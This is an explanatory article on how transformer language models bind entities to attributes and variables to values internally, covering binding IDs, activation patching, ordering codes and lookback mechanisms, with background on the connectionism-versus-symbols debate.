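# How transformers bind variables and process abstract symbols internally

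## Variables, binding and the parts of a transformer

Binding means linking a thing to its attribute, or a variable to its value, within one text or scene. Psychologists study how people do this, such as how someone looking at a green square and a blue circle sees the green as belonging to the square. Programmers use binding whenever they assign a number to a name. Large language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time, need it whenever a passage mentions two or more things of the same kind. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. Transformers have no built-in operation for binding, so any ability they have to do it comes from training.

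Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, give a model two sentences: Alice lives in the capital city of France, and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. They then ask which city Bob lives in. To answer Bangkok, the model needs to link Bob to Thailand. Knowing which names and countries appear in the passage is not enough, because a passage that put Alice in Thailand and Bob in France would contain the same ones, and the answer would be Paris. The model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and keep that fact in its weights, the numbers that training fixes, but it has to get Bob's location from the passage. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the link between Bob and Thailand must be in the activations, the numbers that the network computes afresh for every input.

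### Variables, values and renaming

Programs pose the same problem in a simpler form. For *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on programs containing chains of assignments like the one on the left below. The last line is a query for the value of z.

```
b = 8        m = 8
q = b        t = m
z = q        c = t
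#z:          #c:
```

A variable is a placeholder such as z, and its value is what it stands for in a given text, here 8. A filler is the word or token that occupies a slot, such as Alice in "Alice lives in France" or the letter z in the third line of the program. In a language model, binding is the link the model forms within one text between an entity and its attribute or between a variable and its value.

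The right-hand program is a renaming of the left-hand one. Renaming (alpha-renaming in logic and programming) replaces every occurrence of a name with a new one so that the logical structure stays the same. Two different names must not become the same name. If b and q both became m, the second line would read m = m and the chain would break. A correct renaming leaves the answer at 8, just as Bob is still in Bangkok if Alice is called "Carol" throughout.

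A conventional computer stores each value at an address in memory, and a variable's name is only a label for that address, so renaming the variable doesn't affect the computation. As Wu and colleagues point out, this separates the procedure from the values, so one procedure works on any input. Such a mechanism is content-independent, meaning that it works the same way whichever values fill its slots. Whether transformers have this property is an open empirical question, because each name enters the network as a list of numbers with its own learned associations, and "Alice" has different associations from "m".

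### Inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A learned table, the embedding, gives each token a vector. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update that a standard layer makes, normalisation aside, as a sum:

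new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, another learned table, the unembedding, converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring token is the model's top prediction for the next token.

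Because layers add to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream also has a lot of room. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its size as hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128. The vector at "Thailand" can therefore carry both the meaning of the word and information about whose country it is.

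An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At each position, it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector (not to be confused with the value of a variable). It takes the dot product, q·k, of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one, and divides it by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then sums the value vectors according to the weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where the head reads from, are separable from the value and output matrices, which determine what it copies. Binding needs this separation. For example, a head could pick out a position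 because it goes with Bob and copy the name of a country from it.

### Induction heads

The best-known case of heads working together is the induction head. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the model has to predict C. In an early layer, one head attends from each token to the token before it and writes that token's identity into the current position, so the position of C also contains the information "preceded by B". In a later layer, the induction head at the second B forms a query that matches keys containing B as the predecessor. The head then attends to C and copies it, which raises the score of C as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the paper that made the idea widely known, defines these heads by two steps, which it calls prefix matching and copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer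 is not enough because the token to copy and the later repeat initially have no information in common to match.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe the copying done by induction heads as "largely content-independent". Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a string of tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary and repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which words usually follow which could not have helped. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the same idea to score each head by the average attention it gives, on repeated random tokens, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token.

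Pretrained models also copy by a second route, which Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, trace to heads that carry whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. Token-level heads were vital for copying nonsense. When Feucht and colleagues disabled them, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. How a model copies a string therefore depends partly on whether the string has meaning.

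Induction is also not enough for binding. In the text "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. Bob lives in", the current token, "in", has occurred twice before, once followed by France and once by Thailand, so matching that token alone can't determine which country is right. A head that matched the last three tokens, "Bob lives in", would get it right, and Elhage and colleagues saw signs of heads that match further back. But Feng and Steinhardt's question is worded differently from the passage and asks for a city that the passage never names, so a model can't find the answer by matching a repeated string. It must link Bob to Thailand in some other way. Candidates include binding IDs, which are abstract identifiers that a model adds to both members of a pair, and symbol abstraction heads, whose output encodes a token's role in a pattern more than its identity.

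### Reading information out and swapping it

Researchers can look for such a link by reading the activations or by changing them. One way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the input from an activation vector. To probe for binding, researchers could collect the vectors at the country names in many passages, label each by whether the country belongs to the first or the second person, and fit the classifier. If it does well on new passages, the vectors contain information about which person each country belongs to.

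Barez and colleagues list several ways to over-interpret a probe's success: later layers may never use the information, the probe may detect a correlated property instead, and a flexible probe may compute the answer itself. Correlation is a real risk here because the second person's country usually comes later in the text, so a probe that detected only word position would score just as well. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

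Activation patching changes the activations and watches what happens to the answer. Feng and Steinhardt's version, applied to the example, has four steps (the source passage here is an illustration):

1. Run the model on the passage about Alice and Bob, the target, and save the vectors at every token and layer.
2. Run it on another passage, the source, in which Carol lives in the capital of Egypt and Dave in the capital of Peru, and save those vectors too.
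3. In the target, replace the vectors at "France" with those at "Egypt", and leave everything else as it was.
4. Ask where Alice lives and where Bob lives.

If the model still answers Paris for Alice, the swapped vectors had no visible effect on the answer. If it now answers Cairo for Alice and still Bangkok for Bob, the vectors at that one word were enough to determine Alice's country. The second outcome doesn't show whether the country is tied to Alice by the vectors or by the word's position in the passage, so Feng and Steinhardt intervened on position separately. They also froze the vectors at later words, which the model would otherwise have recomputed partly from the new country, to isolate the effect of that one word.

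Wu and colleagues use the same technique, which they call interchange intervention. Their source is a copy of the program with a different number at the root of the chain, such as 3 instead of 8. They transplant the residual stream at one token and one layer, let the rest of the network run, and count how often the answer changes to the new number. They repeat this across tokens and layers to follow the number through the network.

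Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a reason to rank patching above probing. On the criteria they adopt, an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Probes test only the first condition. Patching tests the second, and a swap that produces a matching wrong answer shows what an error in that state would look like. However, models often hold the same information in several places, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model doesn't use the swapped vectors. According to Barez and colleagues, the components that researchers identify for a behaviour also typically explain, as a set, 60–80% of the variance in it.

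### The dispute over symbols

Long before transformers, cognitive scientists argued about whether neural networks could process symbols. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* compared two theories of mind. On the Classical theory, thinking consists of operations on symbols, and complex mental representations have parts, much as sentences have words. Connectionists proposed to do without such structured expressions and to explain thought by the activity of many simple connected units. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think others with related content. To use an example from Griffiths and colleagues, anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbol system has this property by construction, but a network might learn one sentence and not the other.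 Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a Classical system, but in their view connectionism would then be a theory of the hardware, and thought would still be explained in terms of symbols.

In work culminating in a 2001 book, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued, as Wu and colleagues summarise it, that a network might behave systematically in principle, but only by implementing an architecture with explicit operations for binding variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a related test in which a network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the relation in one pair, same or different, is also the relation in the other. Some researchers had argued that only symbolic systems would generalise on such tasks to new objects. Ordinary networks did generalise, provided that each object was represented as a pattern spread over many units. Inside one of these networks,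 researchers found counterparts of the intermediate judgements ("these two are the same"). No fixed group of neurons held them, and they appeared only after a rotation of the space that the neurons span, which is why the search for binding in transformers is mostly a search for directions and subspaces.

Does a network then need symbols in order to bind? In 1990 Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general method for doing it with vectors. Suppose a single vector or table of numbers has to hold the whole Alice and Bob passage. Adding the four word vectors together fails, since the sum is the same whoever lives where. Smolensky's method multiplies before it adds. Each unit computes the product of one feature of the variable and one feature of its value, and the products for all pairs go into one sum:

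B = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ

Here r₁ and r₂ are the vectors for Alice and Bob, which serve as the variables, and f₁ and f₂ are the vectors for France and Thailand. Let Alice be (1, 0), Bob (0, 1), France (2, 1) and Thailand (4, 3). Then B is a matrix with the rows (2, 4) and (1, 3). Multiplying B by Bob's vector gives (4, 3), which is Thailand. If Alice and Bob swap countries, the rows become (4, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by Bob's vector gives (2, 1), which is France.

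The procedure never depends on which country is in the slot, so it is content-independent by design. But B can get very large, needing a million units when there are 1,000 features on each side. Retrieval by this simple multiplication is exact only if the variables' vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other; otherwise the retrieved value is mixed with others. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, had already noted that the representation "saturates gracefully" as structures grow. The problem is easier for a transformer because it keeps a separate vector for every token. Alice and France need not share one sum, and adding a common identifier to each could be enough.

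Griffiths and colleagues argue that the old arguments no longer distinguish minds from networks, because large language models show comparable systematicity and novelty when researchers judge them by the standards they apply to people. They propose that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problem that a mind or a model solves (the computational level), while networks give an increasingly complete account of the steps by which it does so (the algorithmic level). They grant that the networks learned these abilities from data that symbolic systems generated, including language and computer code. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, an essay on AI's recent progress in mathematics, also takes the connectionist side, arguing that networks can learn irregular as well as regular structure.

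Most of Griffiths and colleagues' evidence is about behaviour, which doesn't settle what mechanism produces it. A model could pass every test of systematicity by implementing symbols, by approximating them, or by a mix of both. They expect the answer to lie somewhere between the extremes and call for work on models' internals to find it. They also caution that circuits found for particular tasks often break under small changes of wording that a human reader would hardly notice.

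### Three tests of content-independence

"Works the same way whichever fillers occupy the slots" is too loose to measure as it stands. Experiments make it precise in three ways.

One way to test for variable binding is to check whether a model's internal code for a binding stays the same when the names change. If the model marks Thailand as belonging to the second person mentioned in a passage, the mark should be the same when the country is Peru or the person is Dave. Researchers can compare average vectors across many passages, or train a probe on one set of names and test it on another. As with anything found by probing, though, a shared code may be present without the model using it.

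A more demanding test is to move the code to other fillers. Researchers take the mark from a passage about some people and countries, insert it into a passage about different ones, and check whether the model's answers change to match the mark. If they do, this shows that the model uses the code and that the code does not depend on the original names.

The hardest test uses symbols that never occurred in the training data, because a mechanism that handles them correctly cannot be relying on anything the model learned about those symbols. Researchers can be sure that a token is unseen only if they control the training data, so most of the evidence here comes from small models trained from scratch. The random strings on which induction heads succeed do not meet this standard, because they are new sequences of tokens from the model's ordinary vocabulary. The heads match a token to its earlier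 occurrence using matrices that training fitted to that vocabulary, and the design does not guarantee a match for a token whose vector was never trained.

Renaming the variables in a problem and checking the answer tests a model's behaviour, which may not reveal how the model binds variables internally. A model might answer correctly after renaming by using different mechanisms for different names. It might also fail even though its binding mechanism works, because it processed the new name incorrectly or made an error between retrieving the value and outputting it.

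## Swapping activations between prompts: binding ID vectors

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a language model tracks who lives where by giving the person and the country the same internal label, which they call a binding ID. In the passage about Alice and Bob, the vector at "Alice" would contain the name plus a label for the first pair, and the vector at "France" would contain the country plus the same label. Bob and Thailand would share a second label. When a question mentions Bob, the model would retrieve the country with Bob's label. The label doesn't depend on the words, so the first pair would get the same one whether it is Alice and France or Carol and Egypt.

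The simplest way to put a word and a label into one vector is to add them, which gives two formulas:

vector at a name = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

vector at a country = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is the entity (Alice), a is the attribute (France) and k is the number of the pair. The f terms represent the word and the b terms represent the binding ID. Names and countries have separate ID vectors, and b_E(2) doesn't have to equal b_A(2), as long as the model treats the two as a match. When asked about the entity with ID k, the model retrieves the attribute with the same ID.

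Feng and Steinhardt tested the hypothesis mostly on LLaMA-30b, which Meta released in 2023, using single-token names and countries. They first tested two predictions that should hold however the model combines word and label, before turning to addition.

### Moving whole vectors

The first prediction, called factorizability, is that the vectors at "France" contain all the information the model uses about Alice's country. The patching experiment supported this. When the researchers patched in a country from another passage, the model output the new country's capital for the first person and the old answer for the second. Patching names had the same kind of effect, provided that the researchers also replaced the vectors at the token after each name, which contained binding information too. When they replaced Alice and France with Carol and Egypt, the model output Cairo for Carol, but for Alice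 it gave all the candidate answers roughly equal scores.

The result also suggests that the model reuses labels across passages. The vectors at "Egypt" came from a passage that never mentioned Alice, yet the model matched them to Alice. If it created new labels for every passage, the imported label should not have matched anyone.

The model might still find Alice's country by its location in the text and ignore any label. To rule this out, Feng and Steinhardt used the way these models encode word order, called rotary position embeddings. Before an attention head compares a query with a key, it rotates each of them by an angle that depends on its position. Leaving out the usual scaling, the score for a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

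score = (R_m q) · (R_n k)

where R_m and R_n are the rotations. The rotation happens inside each attention layer and is not part of the residual stream. The researchers could therefore leave the vector at "France" as it was and change only R_n, so that attention heads treated it as if it stood where "Thailand" stands.

Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two names, then did the same with the countries. A model that bound by location would have reversed its answers. Swapping the names had almost no effect. When the countries were swapped, whichever one appeared later scored a little higher, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a bias, which probably arises because rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens. They correct for it by subtracting the median score that the first or second country gets across all questions.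 Their accuracy figures include this correction and compare only the answers that fit the passage, so guessing scores 0.5 with two pairs and 0.33 with three.

They argue informally for the whole mechanism from these two properties. If the vector at a word can be swapped for any other vector with the same pair number, and the vectors' positions don't matter, then only the pair number can link a name to a country. However, the model had already read the passage in its normal order before anyone moved the vectors, so the label could still come from the order of mention. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) finds that a code for order, the ordering ID, does affect binding.

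### Changing only the label

Whole vectors carry a word and its label together. To test the formulas, Feng and Steinhardt needed to change the label and leave the word alone, but they had no way to isolate b_A(1) or b_A(2). Adding a constant to every f_A and subtracting it from every b_A gives exactly the same sums, so the activations can't show where the word ends and the label begins. The difference between two labels doesn't have this problem:

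Δ_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1)

They estimated the difference vector for countries from 500 samples by subtracting the vector at the first country in one passage from the vector at the second country in another and averaging the results. Any country is equally likely to come first or second, so the parts that represent particular countries cancel in the average. The same procedure on the names gives Δ_E.

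Some small made-up vectors show how a swap works. Let the first two numbers represent the country and the third the label, with France as (2, 1, 0), Thailand as (4, 3, 0), the first label as (0, 0, 1) and the second as (0, 0, 3). In a real model the label is not confined to one coordinate. Then:

- "France" has the vector (2, 1, 1), "Thailand" has (4, 3, 3), and Δ_A is (0, 0, 2).
- Adding Δ_A to the first vector gives (2, 1, 3), which is France with the second label.
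- Subtracting Δ_A from the second gives (4, 3, 1), which is Thailand with the first label.

Bob still has the second label, and France now has it too, so a question about Bob should lead to France and the answer Paris. A question about Alice should lead to Bangkok. If the researchers also swap the labels on the names, Alice and France both have the second label, so the original answers should return.

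LLaMA-30b did all of this almost perfectly. The figures below are accuracies measured against the original passage.

| Question about | No change | Countries' labels swapped | Names' labels swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the intervention had only confused the model, it would have scored about 0.5. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so the effect depends on the directions of Δ_A and Δ_E. When both sets of labels changed, the model received twice as much interference but answered correctly again, which is especially hard to explain as damage.

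The altered labels also worked when the answer took more reasoning. In one variant, the question states that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France to Paris to tan. The larger LLaMA-65b scored only 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people on this harder task. Swapping the countries' labels lowered these scores to 0.25 and 0.28, and swapping the people's labels as well brought them back to 0.71 and 0.77. So the later steps of reasoning used whichever country the labels pointed to.

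Feng and Steinhardt also tested three-term statements, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts." They kept one term the same in both statements, asked about the second and had the model supply the third, in all six arrangements. Swapping one set of labels cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.03 or less every time. But with one term held constant, the model only had to tell two pairs apart.

### Why addition is enough

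A plain sum of word vectors is the same whoever lives where, and adding binding IDs doesn't by itself change that. In the example above, the vectors for France and Thailand add up to (2, 1, 1) + (4, 3, 3) = (6, 4, 4). After the swap, the sum is (2, 1, 3) + (4, 3, 1), which is also (6, 4, 4). Binding IDs would therefore be useless if the model had to keep both countries in one vector.

Addition works because the two sums are at different tokens. The vector at "France" contains one country and one label, so the pairing is unambiguous, and the same is true at "Thailand". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, compare this use of labels to a database in which a shared identifier links two records in separate tables.

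Storing several pairs in a single vector requires an extra operation, such as Smolensky's tensor product. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a more compact method that passes each item through a different fixed matrix before adding. In the example, one matrix would transform everything about the first pair and another everything about the second. The result is the same size as the original vectors, but it becomes harder to read accurately as more items are added.

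Many networks of Smolensky's time used separate storage, giving each position in a string its own group of units. Smolensky called these groups registers and considered them "hardly natural or desirable" in such models because they did not spread the representation of the variable over many units. A transformer has something like a register for each token, but no register belongs permanently to Alice or to the second pair. The binding ID marks which pair a register's contents belong to in the current text, and since the ID is a vector, it can be spread over many dimensions.

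Networks that process images show the same contrast between one vector and many. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, gives each patch a token, and often adds an extra token to summarise the whole image. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), the patch tokens together contain nearly all of the information about which features belong to which object, while the summary token contains less than half. Most of the information in the summary token is quadratic, meaning it depends on products of features. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), Assouel, Campbell and Webb report that vision-language models also use content-independent labels, based on where objects are in the image.

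A sentence can remove the advantage of separate tokens by making one word belong to two pairs. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what each person prepares or consumes. Here "food" goes with Alice for one verb and with Bob for the other. If a model simply added labels for both people and both verbs to the vector at "food", that vector would not record who does which. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger open models made frequent mistakes, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, usually answered correctly even with the shared word. Bogdan and Lindsey didn't examine the internals of those two models, so it is unclear whether the models combine people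 and verbs within one vector or spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens.

### Distances between labels

If labels are vectors, the model could use a fixed set of them, like numbered tags, or any point in some region of the activation space might serve as one. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in the smaller LLaMA-13b. They subtracted the difference vectors from the second pair, so that both pairs had the first pair's label, and accuracy fell to chance. They then made new labels by mixing two difference vectors, taken from passages with three pairs, in varying proportions. They added these labels to both pairs and checked whether accuracy recovered.

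The model stayed near 50% accuracy when the two new labels were close together but answered accurately when they were far apart, even with mixtures well outside the triangle formed by the three original labels. The labels therefore seem to come from a continuous subspace, and they need to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. In the made-up vectors, third numbers of 1 and 1.1 would be easy to confuse, while 1 and 7 would work even though no passage had ever produced a 7.

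This makes binding IDs hard to find with methods that search activations for interpretable features. As Wattenberg and Viégas point out, the labels in a given text could be practically random, as long as they are far apart. A researcher looking for a direction that always means "belongs to Alice" would not find one. According to *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), the 2023 experiments had a related limit because they measured differences between labels on names and differences between labels on countries, but not how the two kinds of label relate to each other or the full subspace they occupy. The 2024 paper looks for that subspace to read whole statements out of a model.

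Feng and Steinhardt suspected that certain attention heads compare the labels. A head could do this by learning query and key matrices that give a high score when two labels match. Oh and Demberg tested this idea in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), using passages about objects in boxes. For each binding ID, they averaged the queries and keys of a group of heads, then used the differences between these averages to shift the heads from one ID to another.

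In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, shifting the queries moved the heads' main focus to the other ID in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. Shifting the keys moved it in 31%. Shifting the queries and the original keys together moved it in only 12%. This is consistent with the heads comparing queries with keys, because the two match again after both are shifted. Matching labels by dot product is therefore well supported in this model, but less so in the other three. The effects in Gemma 3 12B were small. In two Llama 3 models, shifting the keys had a much larger effect than shifting the queries, and shifting both did not cancel the effect. The Llama heads may use the labels in some other way, or the averages may not have captured the labels.

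### Other tasks and other models

A label that doesn't depend on particular words should also work in a different kind of text. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt took difference vectors from several other tasks and applied them to passages with three people and three countries. They first removed the passage's own labels, which reduced the model's accuracy to about chance, and then added the labels from another task.

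| Source of the labels | Accuracy on countries |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| Names first, then countries, in one sentence | 0.87 |
| People and the food they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and their biographies | 0.47 |
| No labels added | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

In the main task, each name shares a sentence with its country, so a label could simply mean "first sentence". The second row rules this out, because the labels worked almost as well in "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", where everything is in the same sentence. Biographies probably scored low because each is about a sentence long and the interventions were designed for single-token attributes. The researchers did not expect them to work on biographies.

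With the colour and shape result, the study passes the first two of the three tests of content-independence, because the label stays the same when the names change and still works on other fillers. The main experiments already suggested this, since one average difference vector works for many names and countries. But Feng and Steinhardt drew those names and countries from a single pool, so the vector might have been specific to those words. Colours and shapes share no words with names and countries, and their labels still raised accuracy from about 0.30 to 0.71. The drop from 0.88 suggests that part of the label depends on the kind of text.

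They did not attempt the third test, which uses tokens absent from the training data. Their names, countries, foods and colours are all ordinary words, and the model had many chances to learn to attach labels to them during training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies a similar swap to small trained models, using entities that were not used to estimate the label vectors.

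Feng and Steinhardt compared this kind of binding across several sizes of model from the LLaMA family and from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. With three pairs, they shifted the labels so that the first name received the second label, the second name the third, and the third name the first. Larger models' answers followed the shift more reliably, and every sufficiently large model in both families showed the effect. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models may be converging on the same internal representations. Two families are weak evidence for that, especially since both are transformers with rotary position embeddings.

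### Longer lists and direct binding

The evidence comes from short, templated passages with two or three pairs each, in which most names and attributes are only one token long. With ten or twenty pairs, a model would have to distinguish many more labels. Earlier work on short lists found strong evidence that models retrieve items by their position in the list, but *Mixing Mechanisms*, a later paper, reports that this mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. Because Feng and Steinhardt froze the other vectors in the passage, their experiments also can't show how a model decides which label to give a word.

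They also found a task in which the model did not use binding IDs at all. It was a multiple-choice question about film reviews, with the options before the review:

```
C: Negative
A: Positive
```

The model has to read the review and reply with the letter for its sentiment. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this when the options came first, so the experiment used tulu-13b, a smaller model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The source prompt had the same two words in the same order but with the letters swapped, so that A was Negative and C was Positive.

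If the model used binding IDs, the vectors at the end of "Negative" would contain the word and the label for the first pair. Both are the same in the two prompts, so copying those vectors between them should have changed nothing. But copying the vectors at the last part of each word and the space after it was enough to reverse almost all the answers. The vectors at "Negative" must therefore have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, because the model writes one member of the pair directly into the vector of the other, without an abstract label.

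They didn't establish whether the task or the model was responsible for the difference. Additional training alone probably doesn't remove binding IDs, since Feng and colleagues later worked with binding vectors in Tulu-2-13b, another instruction-trained model, on passages about people and countries. If the letter C becomes D throughout the prompt, a binding ID at "Negative" stays the same, but a direct binding has to change because it includes the letter. A model that uses direct binding could still answer correctly if it copies every letter equally well, but its answer would depend on how accurately it represents and copies that particular letter.

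## What the identifiers encode: order of mention and type of relation

If the vectors at "France" and "Thailand" carry different labels, something in the passage must determine which label each gets, but Feng and Steinhardt's experiments didn't establish what. An obvious candidate is order of mention, with the first pair getting the first label. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui looked for a code for order in the activations, then changed it to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

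### A direction for order

Each text describes seven boxes with one object in each: coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H, and a coat, a string, a watch and some meat in the other four. The text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the", which the model should complete with "coffee". A box's ordering ID is its place in the order in which the text mentions the boxes, and an object's is its place among the objects, so Box Z and the coffee both come first.

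The researchers collected vectors from 1,000 texts, taken at the box's letter in the final sentence. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method receives no information about order, but in the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly layer 8, one of the main directions sorted the vectors by rank, regardless of the letter on the box. In early and late layers, the ranks were mixed together.

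To test whether the model uses this direction, they moved the vector for the first box along it in equal steps. For the text above, the model completed "Box Z contains the" as follows:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

Three steps should have produced the coat. The researchers attribute the repetition to each rank occupying a stretch of the direction rather than a single point, so a step of fixed size can land in the same stretch twice or skip one. Averaged over many texts, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its rank. The intervention also worked on sentences about people selling, moving or bringing things. It worked in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, as well.

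The direction encodes order rather than binding. When the researchers rewrote the texts so that objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any box, the ranks of objects and boxes along the direction still matched almost as closely as in the originals. The interventions show that these models do use matching ranks to bind objects to boxes. The study examined only the vectors in the final sentence, so it doesn't explain how the model assigns ranks while reading the passage.

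### Token position and rank

This finding concerns order of mention, while Feng and Steinhardt's concerns token position. The two need not conflict, even though the answers hardly changed when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of the two names. In "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", Bob is the sixth token and the second person. Ten extra tokens at the start would make Bob the sixteenth token but still the second person.

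Feng and Steinhardt changed only the token position, after the model had read the passage. Any information at "Bob" marking him as the second person mentioned would have remained after the swap, so their result rules out binding by token position but not by order of mention.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* tests the distinction directly. When the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the passage, the vectors' values along the direction correlated strongly with rank and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also inserted a run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. If each step along the direction meant "a few tokens later", one step from Box Z should then have led to an "ah", but it still led to the second object.

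In most of these texts, the second name is also in the second fact, so "rank" could mean the order of the names or of the facts. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, distinguished these with passages such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Zhou recorded the vector at the last token of the question in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In at least 96% of cases in each model, this vector was closer to the average for questions about facts of the same rank than to the average for names of the same rank. The code therefore seems to represent the fact's rank just before the model answers, though the vectors at the names may still contain the names' ranks.

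Zhou also computed the average change in this vector between questions about, for example, the first and second facts, and added it to the vector for a question about a new list of four facts with new names. Qwen then gave the answer from the fact at the new rank in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%, compared with at most 0.01% for random directions. The shared code for order was therefore usually not enough to redirect Llama's answer.

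### The lookback mechanism

A rank is useful for answering a question only if it gets from the passage to the question and back to the right word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this route and found the same pattern, which they call a lookback, at several points along it:

1. An early token contains a source reference, such as "first character".
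2. Attention copies the reference to a later token, which also contains information that may be needed in future. The copy is the address, and the information next to it is the payload.
3. When the question arrives, attention copies the same reference to a token there. This copy is the pointer.
4. An attention head computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address. The two match, so the head attends to the token with the address and copies the payload forward.

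Programmers call the last step dereferencing a pointer. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn lookbacks because they process a text before receiving any questions about it, and storing addresses beside useful information is easier than working out every possible answer in advance. A lookback resembles an induction head, except that it copies the reference to both the earlier and the later token.

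Their main test case is a story about two people in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person couldn't know. Each character, object and drink has a rank:

| Rank | Character | Object | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bob | bottle | beer |
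| Second | Carla | cup | coffee |

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In layers 20 to 34 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the vector at each character or object word encodes that character's or object's rank. By layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink". Meanwhile, the ranks of Carla and the cup reach the last token of the prompt, where they form a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves the payload, which is the drink's rank and not the word itself. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses "second drink" as its pointer and retrieves "coffee".

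The evidence for this intermediate stage comes from a comparison story with the order reversed and new drinks. Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle, so the answer to the same question is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from this story into the original one. If the vector contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained a rank, it would point to the first drink in the original story, and the model should output "beer". When they copied the vector at layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong for both stories and could not have come from a vector that only carried the answer across. After layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases.

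To test the addresses, the researchers swapped the order of the two sentences without changing any words. They then replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the vectors at the same words in the reordered story, where beer was the second drink. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer with the other drink.

In a third experiment, they replaced the vectors at the characters and objects while freezing those at the drinks, and the answer changed again. When they didn't freeze the drink vectors, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the new ranks reached both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched. Feng and Steinhardt's double swap of labels restored the original answers for the same reason.

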